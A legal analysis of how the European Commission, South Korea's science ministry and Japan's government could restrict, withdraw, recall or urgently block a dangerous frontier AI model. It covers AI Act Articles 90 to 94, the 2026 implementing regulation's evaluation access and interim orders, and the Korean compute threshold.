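# Powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous frontier AI model in EU, Korean and Japanese law

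## What does it mean for a government to stop an AI model?

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training. Its developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the output is good. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer questions, and other companies build products on it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

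Governments worry about frontier models, as they do about some chemicals and medicines, because a product with many good uses may also hurt a lot of people. A model might help an attacker break into a power grid's control system, or act in ways its operators cannot correct. South Korean lawmakers wrote their safety rules for the largest models with that loss of control in mind, according to the January 2026 Kyunghyang Shinmun report *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*.

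Between 2024 and 2025, the European Union, South Korea and Japan each adopted a general law on AI. Whether a government could use these laws to stop a dangerous model depends on where the model runs, how early the government acts, what it wants the developer to do, and whether it can give orders or only make requests. Each law defines the models it covers differently, and none uses "frontier model" as a legal category.

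### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls. Users send questions to those servers and receive only the answers, so nobody outside the company holds the model's weights. The developer can quickly change the model, refuse a customer, block a country or switch the model off for everyone. A government with power over the developer therefore has indirect power over the model.

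The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file that anyone can download, copy, alter and run on their own hardware, though the largest models need expensive machines. The developer usually does not know who has copies and cannot disable them. Deleting the file from its own website does not affect copies people have already downloaded. A hosted model effectively becomes an open-weight model if someone steals its weights and posts them online.

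The EU's AI Act covers models that are given away as well as those that are sold. It places its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that providers of the most capable models keep their extra safety duties even when they release the model as open source.

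### Four moments at which a state might act

The earliest point at which a government could stop a model is during internal use, when the developer's own staff usually test it and often work with it before any customer sees it. Stopping a model at this stage means telling a company what it may do with its own software on its own machines, and a law about selling products is poorly suited to that. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as the recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act, confirms. A company that runs part of its ordinary business on an unreleased model is a harder case. The Act's term "putting into service" covers a developer's "own use", but its definition mentions only AI systems, not models. Korean law has a similar difficulty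 because it defines a developer as someone who develops *and provides* AI, so a company that provides its model to nobody may fall outside the law altogether.

The next stage is just before release, when the developer has finished the model and intends to launch it. A refusal disrupts the public least at this point, because nobody depends on the model yet. The government also knows least about the model, because nobody outside the company has used it much. Medicines and airliners need a permit before sale, but none of the three laws requires one for a frontier model, so a government that wants to prevent a launch needs another legal ground for acting against that particular model.

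Once the model is on the market, evidence of harm can build up, and if the model is hosted, the developer can still shut it off. Most of the powers in the three laws apply at this stage.

Last, an order to the developer of an open-weight model can end downloads from the developer's own site, but it does not remove any copies that other people already have. The government would have to find those people, many of them abroad, and deal with them separately.

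### Restrict, withdraw, recall

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, which the European Commission would use against a dangerous model, the Commission may request a provider to restrict the model's "making available on the market", withdraw it or recall it. These terms come from product-safety law, which authorities have long used to remove faulty goods such as toys and kettles from shops. The Act defines them in Article 3, which the Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces in full.

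| Term | Meaning under Article 3 | What the definition covers |
|---|---|---|
| Making available on the market | Supply for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | AI systems and general-purpose models |
| Placing on the market | The first making available | AI systems and general-purpose models |
| Withdrawal | Any measure that aims to keep something in the supply chain from being made available | AI systems only |
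| Recall | Any measure that aims to return something to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use, once deployers have it | AI systems only |
| Restriction | None given | Nothing |

An AI system is the finished product a person uses, such as a chatbot with its web page, filters and user accounts. The model is a component of the system, and the same model may be used in hundreds of systems. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the withdrawal or recall of "the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*, text as of 27 July 2026), but Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for a system. EU lawmakers could have closed this gap that same month, when a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the Act. The amendments added definitions of small and mid-sized companies to Article 3 and reworded the definition of safety components, but left the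 definitions of withdrawal and recall unchanged, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which marks every change.

The gap probably does not prevent the Commission from making the request. Article 93 expressly refers to the model, and EU courts avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. The obvious solution is to read the two definitions as also covering models.

It is less clear whether a request to recall a model would oblige its provider to cut off companies that build the model into their own systems, and with them those companies' customers. Read literally, a recall concerns something that "deployers" already have, and a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system for more than personal, non-professional purposes. But a model often goes first to one of these companies, which the Act calls downstream providers. The phrase "disabling the use" suggests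 that a recall of a hosted model would reach them, since the provider would have to close access and every product that relied on the model would fail. A company whose product stopped working would have good reason to argue for a narrower reading.

"Restrict" is the least precise of the three words. In ordinary language it could mean keeping a model out of certain products or supplying it only to vetted customers. For example, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws might be supplied only to security researchers. Because the word is not defined, the Commission would have to state in each request what limit it wanted.

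### From advice to an emergency order

Advice is the weakest instrument. An authority tells a company what it thinks the company should do, and the company may legally decline. Japanese lawyers call this administrative guidance, and Japan's AI law gives the government no stronger power. Companies may well follow such advice anyway, because they care about their reputation and will have to deal with the same officials again.

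Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine, but the request does not itself switch the model off.

A company has a legal duty to obey a binding order, and disobeying it is itself a breach. South Korea's science ministry can issue such orders to correct a violation or suspend the activity behind it. The ranking here is by legal form, and a legally weaker measure can put more pressure on a company. A rich company may take a request backed by a huge fine more seriously than a formal order backed by a trivial one.

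An emergency order differs from an ordinary one mainly in timing. Ordinarily, an authority investigates, hears the company's side and concludes that the company broke the law before it imposes anything, which can take many months. With an emergency order, the authority acts first, for a limited time and on strong signs of danger, and decides afterwards whether the company broke the law. EU law calls this an interim measure, and the Commission gained such a power in 2026.

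### The three laws

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for classifying the most capable models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The heaviest duties fall on providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission says the category covers the most advanced models of the moment, which only a handful of companies make, so it is close to the ordinary meaning of "frontier model".

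A model can enter that category because its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These abilities are hard for regulators to measure, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can change the threshold as training methods and hardware improve.

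South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), by Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, describes the law as a less stringent version of the EU model and translates its article on AI safety. The article requires companies to assess and reduce risks throughout the life of certain very large AI systems, and to monitor for accidents. A government decree limits these duties to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

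All three Korean conditions must hold, so the Korean safety article covers far fewer models than the EU's systemic-risk rules. For example, EU law presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The Korean article does not apply to that model, however dangerous it turns out to be. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold, but the Korean ministry has no equivalent power.

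The Korean conditions may not have covered any model when the law took effect. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, the government said in January 2026 that no model in the world met the standard. Park cites projections by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing use, that put two American models from 2025 well above 10^26, with about 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. He calls such figures speculative because they are outside estimates. If these figures are roughly right, the government's statement can be true only if both models failed at least one of the two other conditions, which leave a good deal to the ministry's judgement.

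The Korean rules were also still unfinished in the summer of 2026. On 24 August the Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, commented on the ministry's draft notice on how companies should carry out the safety duty. In *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), BSA complained that neither the law nor the draft makes clear whether the duty applies to a model or to a system, a gap similar to the EU's. The draft also counts later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 total, so a company that substantially modifies another company's model could become responsible for the whole duty. BSA has an interest in lighter rules and asked the ministry to postpone the notice, but the text supports its point about the wording. The ministry has also announced a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, during which it investigates and fines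 only in grave cases such as loss of life.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, Law No. 53 of 2025, took effect on 4 June 2025, except for the chapters on a national AI plan and a new AI Strategy Headquarters, which took effect on 1 September. The prime minister chairs the headquarters and the other ministers sit on it, so the law has the cabinet's backing but no dedicated regulator. Park classes it as "soft law" that relies on government guidance, cooperation with companies and international norms, and it contains no penalties. It also sets no computing threshold and has no special category for powerful models, so a frontier model falls under the same provisions as a small firm's translation tool.

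## When can the European Commission ask for a model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled?

The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. National authorities check most AI products but have no enforcement powers over the models those products are built on, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service. The Commission's powers over these models apply from 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect.

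The ordinary route to a withdrawal starts with a warning or a suspicion. The AI Office collects documents, tests the model and talks to the provider, and the Commission then decides whether to request the withdrawal. Articles 90 to 93 of the Act set out these steps in order, but the Commission can skip several of them. How many it can skip depends on how one reads a line in Article 93.

### Warnings and documents

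The European Commission says it has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category, according to the Commission's *Article 90* page. At least a simple majority of the panel (31 of 60 members) must vote for the alert, under a rule that SpringLex reproduces in *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The alert must name a contact at the provider and give the facts and the panel's reasons.

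An alert does not oblige the Commission to act. After informing the AI Board, on which each member state has a seat, the Commission "may" use its powers to look into the matter, and it has no deadline for deciding. Lawmakers evidently expected some response, because the Act's preamble refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (European Commission, *Recital 163*). But recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, only help courts to interpret the articles and do not create duties of their own.

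The AI Office may also investigate without an alert, either on its own initiative or at a national authority's request, according to recital 162 (reproduced in *Recital 162* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Companies that build products on a model can also complain about its provider. So a panel that is split on whether a model is dangerous cannot block an investigation.

The AI Office will usually ask for documents first. Under Article 91, the Commission may request the technical documentation and risk assessments that the provider must already keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The provider "shall supply" the information requested (European Commission, *Article 91*). The scientific panel can also ask the Commission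 to send a request on its behalf, so that its experts can check a suspicion before they vote on an alert.

### Testing the model

The AI Office can also evaluate a model, with its own staff or outside experts testing it directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it must first consult the AI Board and have one of two grounds. It may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it already has is insufficient. It may also evaluate models in the systemic-risk category, which includes most frontier models, to investigate systemic risks, and for this it does not have to request documents first.

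*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out what access the Commission's examiners can get to a model. At a minimum, they would use an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send questions to the model. They would see roughly what a paying customer sees, with the provider's filters in place. The Commission may also demand the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. Access may include everything the provider's own employees have, and the regulation does not limit it to that.

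The Commission sets out the access it wants in a decision, which must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. The decision may also set minimum speeds. Without them, a provider could stall a serious test, which can run to many thousands of questions, by responding slowly. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the examiners' activity. Otherwise, the provider might read the test questions and tune its model to pass them.

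When the Commission published a draft of these rules in March 2026, the law firm CMS noted in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) how broad the access powers were and advised providers to prepare early. With such broad access, a copy of the weights held outside the company gives thieves a new target. The regulation therefore requires the Commission to check experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and the experts must follow security protocols throughout their appointment.

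The experts must also be independent of the provider. The Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It normally chooses experts through an open call, but it may appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which is faster. A provider that doubts an expert's independence can send the Commission its objections, but the Commission may keep the expert unless the objections prove "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert is not independent.

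### Dialogue and commitments

The AI Office may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests information, before it requests access to the model, and before the Commission requests measures. The Act prescribes no form or length for these talks. The provider cannot insist on them, because the Act only provides that the AI Office "may" start them.

Talks held before the Commission requests measures can end the case. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It has long closed competition cases in this way. If an AI provider committed to supplying its model only to vetted customers, the Commission would in effect obtain a restriction without having to prove it was necessary.

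A problem arises if the commitments later prove too weak. The 2026 implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen closed fining proceedings, for example when the provider breaks its commitments or the model's systemic risks change significantly, but Article 93 has no such clause for requests. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission, having declared the matter finished, may no longer ask for a withdrawal. This argument would be weak if the model had since become more dangerous, because the Commission would be acting on new facts, but stronger if the Commission had simply changed its mind.

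### The three kinds of request

Article 93(1) lists the measures that the Commission may request in three points, each with different conditions, according to the text on the European Commission's page.

| Point | What the Commission may request | Condition in that point |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None beyond the duties themselves |
| (b) | Measures to mitigate a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
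| (c) | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | None |

All three points share an opening condition: the Commission may make a request only "where necessary and appropriate".

Point (a) covers Articles 53 and 54 but, oddly, not Article 55, which contains the duties that matter most for a dangerous model. Article 53 sets out the basic duties of all providers, such as keeping technical documentation and giving information to companies that build on the model. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

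If a provider guards the weights of a very capable model badly, the Commission cannot use point (a) to request better security. It can evaluate the model and then request mitigation under point (b), or it can start proceedings for a fine. It may also be able to request under point (c) that the provider stop supplying the model altogether. It would be strange if the Commission could request a withdrawal at once but had to complete an evaluation before requesting better security. Perhaps the lawmakers wanted an evaluation before the Commission told a provider how to manage its risks, or perhaps they made a drafting mistake.

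Point (c) is also wider than point (b) because it refers simply to "the model", whereas point (b) depends on a systemic risk. On its wording, point (c) covers any general-purpose model, including one that the Commission has not yet placed in the systemic-risk category. That could help if a model trained with fairly little computing power turned out to be dangerous before then.

### Must withdrawal be a last resort?

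There are two main ways to read point (c). On the wider reading, the Commission may ask for a withdrawal as soon as it has good reason to, whether or not it has evaluated the model or requested milder measures. On the narrower reading, the Commission must first try, or at least rule out, requests under points (a) and (b).

The wording favours the wider reading. Lawmakers made point (b) conditional on an evaluation but included no such condition in point (c), though they could have if they had wanted it. The preamble also fits this reading. Recital 164, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 164*, lists risk mitigation measures "as well as" restriction, withdrawal and recall. That phrase doesn't suggest that one must come before the other.

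The best argument for the narrower reading is that, under the wider one, the Commission would need a completed evaluation to request a safety filter but not to request that the whole model be taken off the European market. Courts are reluctant to accept that a harsher measure should be easier to impose than a milder one. "Necessary" also has a fairly strict meaning in EU law, because the principle of proportionality requires an EU institution to choose the least burdensome of several suitable measures. If a provider can fix a fault in a week, the Commission would find it hard to show that a withdrawal is necessary, though it might justify a restriction for that week.

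Product-safety law gives the narrower reading only limited support. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, as amended (EUR-Lex, 2024), does contain last-resort rules. Under Article 16, authorities must ensure that a product is withdrawn or recalled if the company fails to correct the problem. Under Article 19, they must do so for products that present a serious risk if there is no "other effective means available". But for providers of general-purpose models, Article 94 of the AI Act brings in only Article 18 of the regulation, which covers procedure. Article 16 also allows an authority to demand immediate withdrawal or recall as a first corrective step, so even makers of ordinary products cannot always count on a milder request first.

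Another dispute is whether the provider must have broken the law. Recital 164 describes requests for measures, including withdrawal, as ways of enforcing "the obligations", which suggests that the Commission needs a breach. However, point (b) requires only serious concern about a risk, and point (c) does not mention a breach. The dispute may rarely matter for a systemic-risk model, because Article 55 requires its provider to mitigate systemic risks, so failing to address a large risk will usually be a breach. It would matter if a provider had done everything that anyone could reasonably expect and the model was still dangerous.

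The text as a whole supports the view that the Commission can request a withdrawal without completing an evaluation, but it must have solid evidence of the danger and explain why a restriction or a fix would not be enough. Without an evaluation, that evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the provider's own test results or a serious incident. If time allows, the Commission would still be wise to evaluate the model first, because a court might read the text as requiring it.

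### Does a provider have to comply?

The word "request" suggests that a provider may refuse, and several features of the Act support that reading. A provider "shall supply" the information that the Commission requests under Article 91, and Article 92 contains a similar duty for access, but Article 93 has no such sentence. Within Article 93, only commitments become "binding", and only by a decision. Lawmakers used stronger language in the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, which lets the AI Office "order" companies to bring certain AI systems into line with the Act (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

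However, it would be odd if the Commission could fine a company for declining something it was free to decline. Recital 164 also describes requests as a means by which providers' obligations "should be enforceable". And a "request" can be binding in this part of the Act. The Commission's implementing regulation refers to a "decision requesting access" to a model, and the provider must grant that access. Decisions bind the companies they are addressed to, so the Commission would have a better case that a withdrawal request was binding if it issued the request as a decision.

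The Omnibus also includes an example of a truly voluntary request. When the AI Office sends a company a "simple request" for information about an AI system, it must state that the company has no obligation to answer. Article 93 contains no such statement.

So a request under Article 93 is best understood as a demand backed by a fine.

### The provider's right to be heard

A provider has a right to respond before the Commission acts against its model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, Article 18 of the 2019 market surveillance regulation applies to providers of general-purpose models "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes). Under that article, an authority must give a company at least 10 working days to be heard before it adopts any "measure, decision or order". The authority must also state the exact grounds for its action, notify the company without delay and tell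 it how to challenge the action.

A provider would very probably have these rights against a withdrawal request, though it could be argued that a request is not a "measure, decision or order". A request that can lead to a fine has serious legal effects, and Article 94 would give providers very little protection if it did not cover such requests.

Ten working days is a short time for a company to answer a claim that its main product is dangerous. In fining proceedings, a provider has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and can ask to see the Commission's file. The implementing regulation rules out access to the file before those findings are sent. A provider that faces only a request for withdrawal might therefore have to respond to the stated grounds without seeing all the evidence behind them.

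The Commission can also act without waiting the 10 days if health, safety or another public interest that the law protects makes the matter too urgent to hear the provider first. It must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review what it did. This exception applies to the ordinary route and is separate from the Commission's new power to order interim measures.

### An example with dates

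Suppose a provider released a hosted model in 2026, and in January 2027 the scientific panel suspects that the model can guide amateurs through attacks on water treatment plants. The dates below are invented and assume that everyone works quickly.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Time limit in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The panel votes and sends an alert | None |
| 18 January | The Commission requests documents by 1 February | None for sending the request; the Commission sets the period for the answer and may extend it |
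| 3 February | After consulting the Board, the Commission requests access to the model by 8 February | None for sending the request; the Commission sets the period for access |
| 8 to 26 February | Experts test the model and confirm the suspicion | None |
| 1 to 5 March | In a structured dialogue, the provider offers a new filter, which the AI Office finds too weak | None, and the step is optional |
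| 8 March | The Commission sends the provider its grounds for a withdrawal and invites a response | At least 10 working days, which end on 22 March |
| 23 March | The Commission requests that the provider withdraw the model by 30 March | None; the Commission chooses the date |

The procedure takes 71 days, and the law sets a number of days for only one step, the hearing. The response period starts on the working day after the provider receives the grounds, so the first of the 10 days is 9 March.

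The wider reading of point (c) would shorten this timeline. If the provider's documents confirmed the danger on 1 February, the Commission could invite a response that day and request the withdrawal on 16 February, 36 days after the alert. In an urgent case, it could request the withdrawal on 1 February and hear the provider afterwards.

The procedure could also take far longer, because the Commission could leave the scientists' alert unanswered for months, or test the model for a year, without missing any deadline. For AI systems, by contrast, the Omnibus gives the AI Office four months to say whether it will act when a national authority asks it to examine a system that the Office supervises.

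### Models released before August 2025

Article 111(3) of the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply with their duties for general-purpose models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 came out before the 2025 cut-off, while OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after it. By the end of 2026 the most capable models are all newer than the cut-off, so the extra time mainly protects older models that people still use.

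During this period, the Commission can make little use of point (a) against an older model, because it can hardly ask a provider to meet duties that are not yet due. It can still evaluate a model in the systemic-risk category to investigate its risks, because this ground for evaluation does not require a breach. It could then request mitigation under point (b), which depends on concern about a risk.

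It is less clear whether the Commission could request a withdrawal. If point (c) requires a breach, the provider of an older model would have a good defence until August 2027. If a serious risk is enough, the Commission could act now. The disagreement about recital 164 matters here, because the argument that an unmitigated risk is nearly always a breach of Article 55 fails while the provider does not yet have to comply with that article. The provider's position still seems weaker, because lawmakers gave it time to comply with its duties but did not promise that it could keep a dangerous model on the market in the meantime.

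A company could also try to claim the extra time for a newer model by presenting it as an update of an old one. That argument would be harder to defend the more the company had retrained the model.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus left Articles 90 to 94 unchanged. It amended Article 111, but only to change the rules on high-risk AI systems and to give some generators of synthetic content until 2 December 2026 to comply with a transparency duty. The deadline for older general-purpose models stayed at 2 August 2027.

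The Omnibus's larger change was to give the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. An example is a chatbot that a frontier developer builds on its own model. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and certain systems that police or banks provide. The AI Office also gained responsibility for AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

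For these systems the AI Office has the full powers of a market surveillance authority. It can prohibit a product, or order its withdrawal or recall, if the company fails to correct the problem or if the breach or risk persists. It must first notify the national authorities concerned, and it can impose daily penalties on a company that disobeys. This power looks much stronger than the one in Article 93, but whether the AI Office can use it depends on what is wrong with the system. The Act's heaviest duties for systems cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and the Omnibus postponed them until December 2027 or August 2028. A general chatbot may break few of the rules that already apply, even if the model behind it is dangerous. The AI Office would then have to rely on the word "risk" in the 2019 regulation, and the company would reply that the Office's job is to enforce the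 AI Act's obligations.

An order would also cover only the system, not the model. If a developer ran its own chatbot and sold other companies access to the model, the AI Office might be able to order the chatbot off the market, but the Commission would still have to use Article 93 to ask the developer to stop selling that access.

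## Can the Commission block a model before its release or in an emergency?

The ordinary route under Article 93 ends with a request from the Commission. Since 10 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to issue an emergency order before establishing that the provider broke the law. Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation on evaluations and fines, it may "by decision, order interim measures" against a provider, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

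Such a decision is binding, so on paper it is the closest thing in EU law to an emergency stop for a frontier model. But the Commission may not have had the authority to create this power. The Commission can also only issue an order if there is an apparent breach of the AI Act, which a company can hardly commit before it has released anything.

### Urgency and serious damage

The Commission must show "urgency due to a risk of serious damage". The regulation does not define urgency, but in EU law it usually means the damage would happen before the authority could finish an ordinary case. The Commission would easily meet that test if a company were about to publish a dangerous open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. For a hosted model, it would have to explain why a few more weeks of access mattered.

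The English text refers to serious damage to "health, safety requirements, or other grounds relating to the public interest", which is odd because grounds are not normally things that can be damaged. In the German version, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the serious damage concerns only health, while safety requirements and the public interest are separate reasons for urgency. All the language versions have equal legal force, and EU courts settle such conflicts by looking at the purpose of the rule.

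The drafters seem to have combined wording from two older texts. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, contains almost the same phrase about urgency and serious damage. The list of health, safety and public interest closely follows Article 18 of the 2019 market surveillance regulation, on when an authority may act before hearing a company. This fits with Bertuzzi (2025), who reported in *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* that the Commission, then still writing the regulation, was drawing on precedents. To be safe, the Commission would have to show a risk of serious damage whichever interest it relied on.

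### An apparent breach of the Act

The Commission must also make "a prima facie finding of an infringement". The evidence, taken at face value, must point to a breach, though the provider may later rebut it. An internal test report might be enough if it showed that the provider of a systemic-risk model knew about a serious danger and did nothing.

The Commission cannot use its emergency power under Article 5(3) against a provider that has done everything the Act requires, even if the model is dangerous. In this respect the emergency power is narrower than the ordinary power under Article 93, which arguably lets the Commission request a withdrawal without alleging a breach.

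The condition also protects models released before August 2025. Their providers have until August 2027 to comply, and before then the Commission will struggle to find even an apparent breach, however urgent the danger.

### Must the Commission act before it opens a case?

Article 5(3) applies "before opening proceedings", meaning before the formal case that can end in a fine begins. Read literally, this wording means the Commission loses the power once it opens that case. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, calls this "an arbitrary constraint". Investigations of complex models take a long time, and the danger may only become clear partway through.

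The drafters may have meant Article 5(3) to make interim measures available even before the Commission opens a case, not only then, since Article 5(2) lets it use its other powers at that stage. But Article 5(3) does not grant the power to impose interim measures after a case opens, and a court would be reluctant to infer a power to ban a product. The Commission can avoid the problem by delaying the formal case, since it can request documents and test the model without one. The regulation does not settle what happens to an existing order once a case opens.

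Uuk also asked the Commission to confirm that the power covers models already on sale. The final text does not confirm this, but the power probably does cover them, because "making available" is not limited to the first supply. An order could therefore stop further supply of a model that people have used for a year. For a hosted model, that would mean closing access.

### Duration and the right to be heard

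Article 5(3) sets no maximum length for an order, no rule on renewal and no duty to lift the order if the suspicion proves wrong. The word "interim" implies that an order is temporary, and a court would expect the Commission to set an end date.

Article 5(3) does not mention a hearing either, but Article 94 of the AI Act already gives model providers the right to be heard that makers of ordinary products have. That right applies more clearly to an interim measure than to a request, because an interim measure takes the form of a decision. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, therefore goes too far in objecting that Article 5(3) denies providers this right.

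In practice the Commission would usually rely on the exception that lets it act first and hear the provider afterwards, because a serious emergency could not wait 10 working days. CCIA Europe also wanted the Commission to need evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk, a stricter test than serious damage, but the Commission did not adopt it.

### Emergency powers in other EU laws

The Commission can also order interim measures under Regulation 1/2003 on competition, the Digital Markets Act (which restrains the largest technology companies, or "gatekeepers") and the Digital Services Act. Like Article 5(3), all three laws require an apparent infringement, but they differ from it in other ways.

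| Law | Where lawmakers or the Commission put the power | Damage | Timing | Length of an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 1/2003, Article 8 | Main law | Serious and irreparable, to competition | No rule on when proceedings open | Fixed period, renewable |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 24 | Main law | Serious and irreparable, for business users or end users | Only in opened proceedings | Fixed period, renewable |
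| Digital Services Act, Article 70 | Main law | Serious, for users of the service | In proceedings that may lead to a finding of non-compliance | Fixed period, renewable |
| AI implementing regulation, Article 5(3) | Commission regulation | Serious, to health, safety requirements or other public interests | Before proceedings open | No rule |

The AI rule is the loosest of the four on duration, and it does not require irreparable damage. It also reverses the order in the two digital laws, under which a formal case comes before interim measures.

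Emergency orders can take months, even when nobody disputes the Commission's power to issue them. In June 2019 the Commission formally told the chipmaker Broadcom that it planned to suspend exclusivity terms in some of its contracts. It issued the order almost four months later, in October. This was its first interim order in a competition case in 18 years. The threat of an order can work faster. In April 2024 the Commission told TikTok that it intended to suspend a scheme in the TikTok Lite app that paid users for watching videos, because it feared the scheme was addictive. TikTok voluntarily suspended the scheme two days later.

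A frontier developer might react as TikTok did, especially if a short delay would fix the problem. A company that had spent billions on a model and believed it was safe would have more reason to go to court, where it could challenge the Commission's power itself.

### Did the Commission have the authority to create this power?

The European Parliament and the Council, the EU's lawmakers, wrote the AI Act. The Commission wrote the implementing regulation alone, which it may do only within the limits the Act sets. It relied on Article 92(6), which authorises it to lay down detailed arrangements and conditions for evaluating models, and Article 101(6), which authorises detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine.

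An order to keep a model off the market is hard to classify as either an evaluation or a safeguard for the provider. It is not part of the fining proceedings either, because the Commission may use it only before they open. Article 1 of the regulation, which sets out its scope, mentions only evaluations and fining proceedings. EU institutions must give reasons for the rules they adopt, but the preamble does not mention interim measures. Recital 2 refers only to the Commission's ability to "request measures" before it opens a case.

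CCIA Europe made the main objection in April 2026, while the text was still a draft. It argued that the AI Act and the market surveillance regulation allow such measures only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements. It asked the Commission to delete the paragraph. The comparison with systems is fair. Article 79 of the AI Act requires national authorities to take "provisional measures" against a risky AI system if its operator does not fix it, but the Act's section on models has no similar provision. Lawmakers could also have copied the interim measures in the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, both adopted in 2022, but did not.

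BSA (2026) described Article 92 as "an evaluation power, not an intervention power" when it objected to a different part of the draft, which concerned examiners modifying a model's system state. If Article 92 does not allow examiners to alter a running model, it can hardly allow the Commission to ban one.

EU case law also supports the objectors. In a 2014 judgment about EURES, the EU's job-search network, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it. Adding a power to ban a product, even briefly, looks like supplementing the law.

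The best reply comes from a 1980 competition case. Camera Care, a British retailer, had asked the Commission for urgent measures against the camera maker Hasselblad. The Commission answered that it had no such power because the competition regulation of the time did not mention one. The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that the Commission's power to order companies to end an infringement would be ineffective if the Commission could not also prevent serious damage in the meantime. Defenders of Article 5(3) can argue that the AI Act works the same way. The Act makes the Commission solely responsible for enforcing the rules on models and lets it request a withdrawal, which may come too late without an emergency measure. On this view, Article 5(3) only spells out a power that the Act already implies.

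Uuk strongly supported the power on policy grounds. He wrote that it follows from the precautionary principle and that failures of a non-compliant model can quickly spread to the companies and users that depend on it. These are good reasons to grant the power, but they do not show that lawmakers did so.

The 1980 case weakens the Commission's position here, because the Court required interim measures to stay within what the Commission could order in its final decision. The Court applied this limit in 1984, when it annulled an interim order that required Ford to keep supplying right-hand-drive cars to German dealers. Under the AI Act, the case that follows an interim order can end in a fine, but at every stage the Commission can only request a withdrawal, not order one. An interim ban would therefore be stronger than anything the Commission could impose in its final decision.

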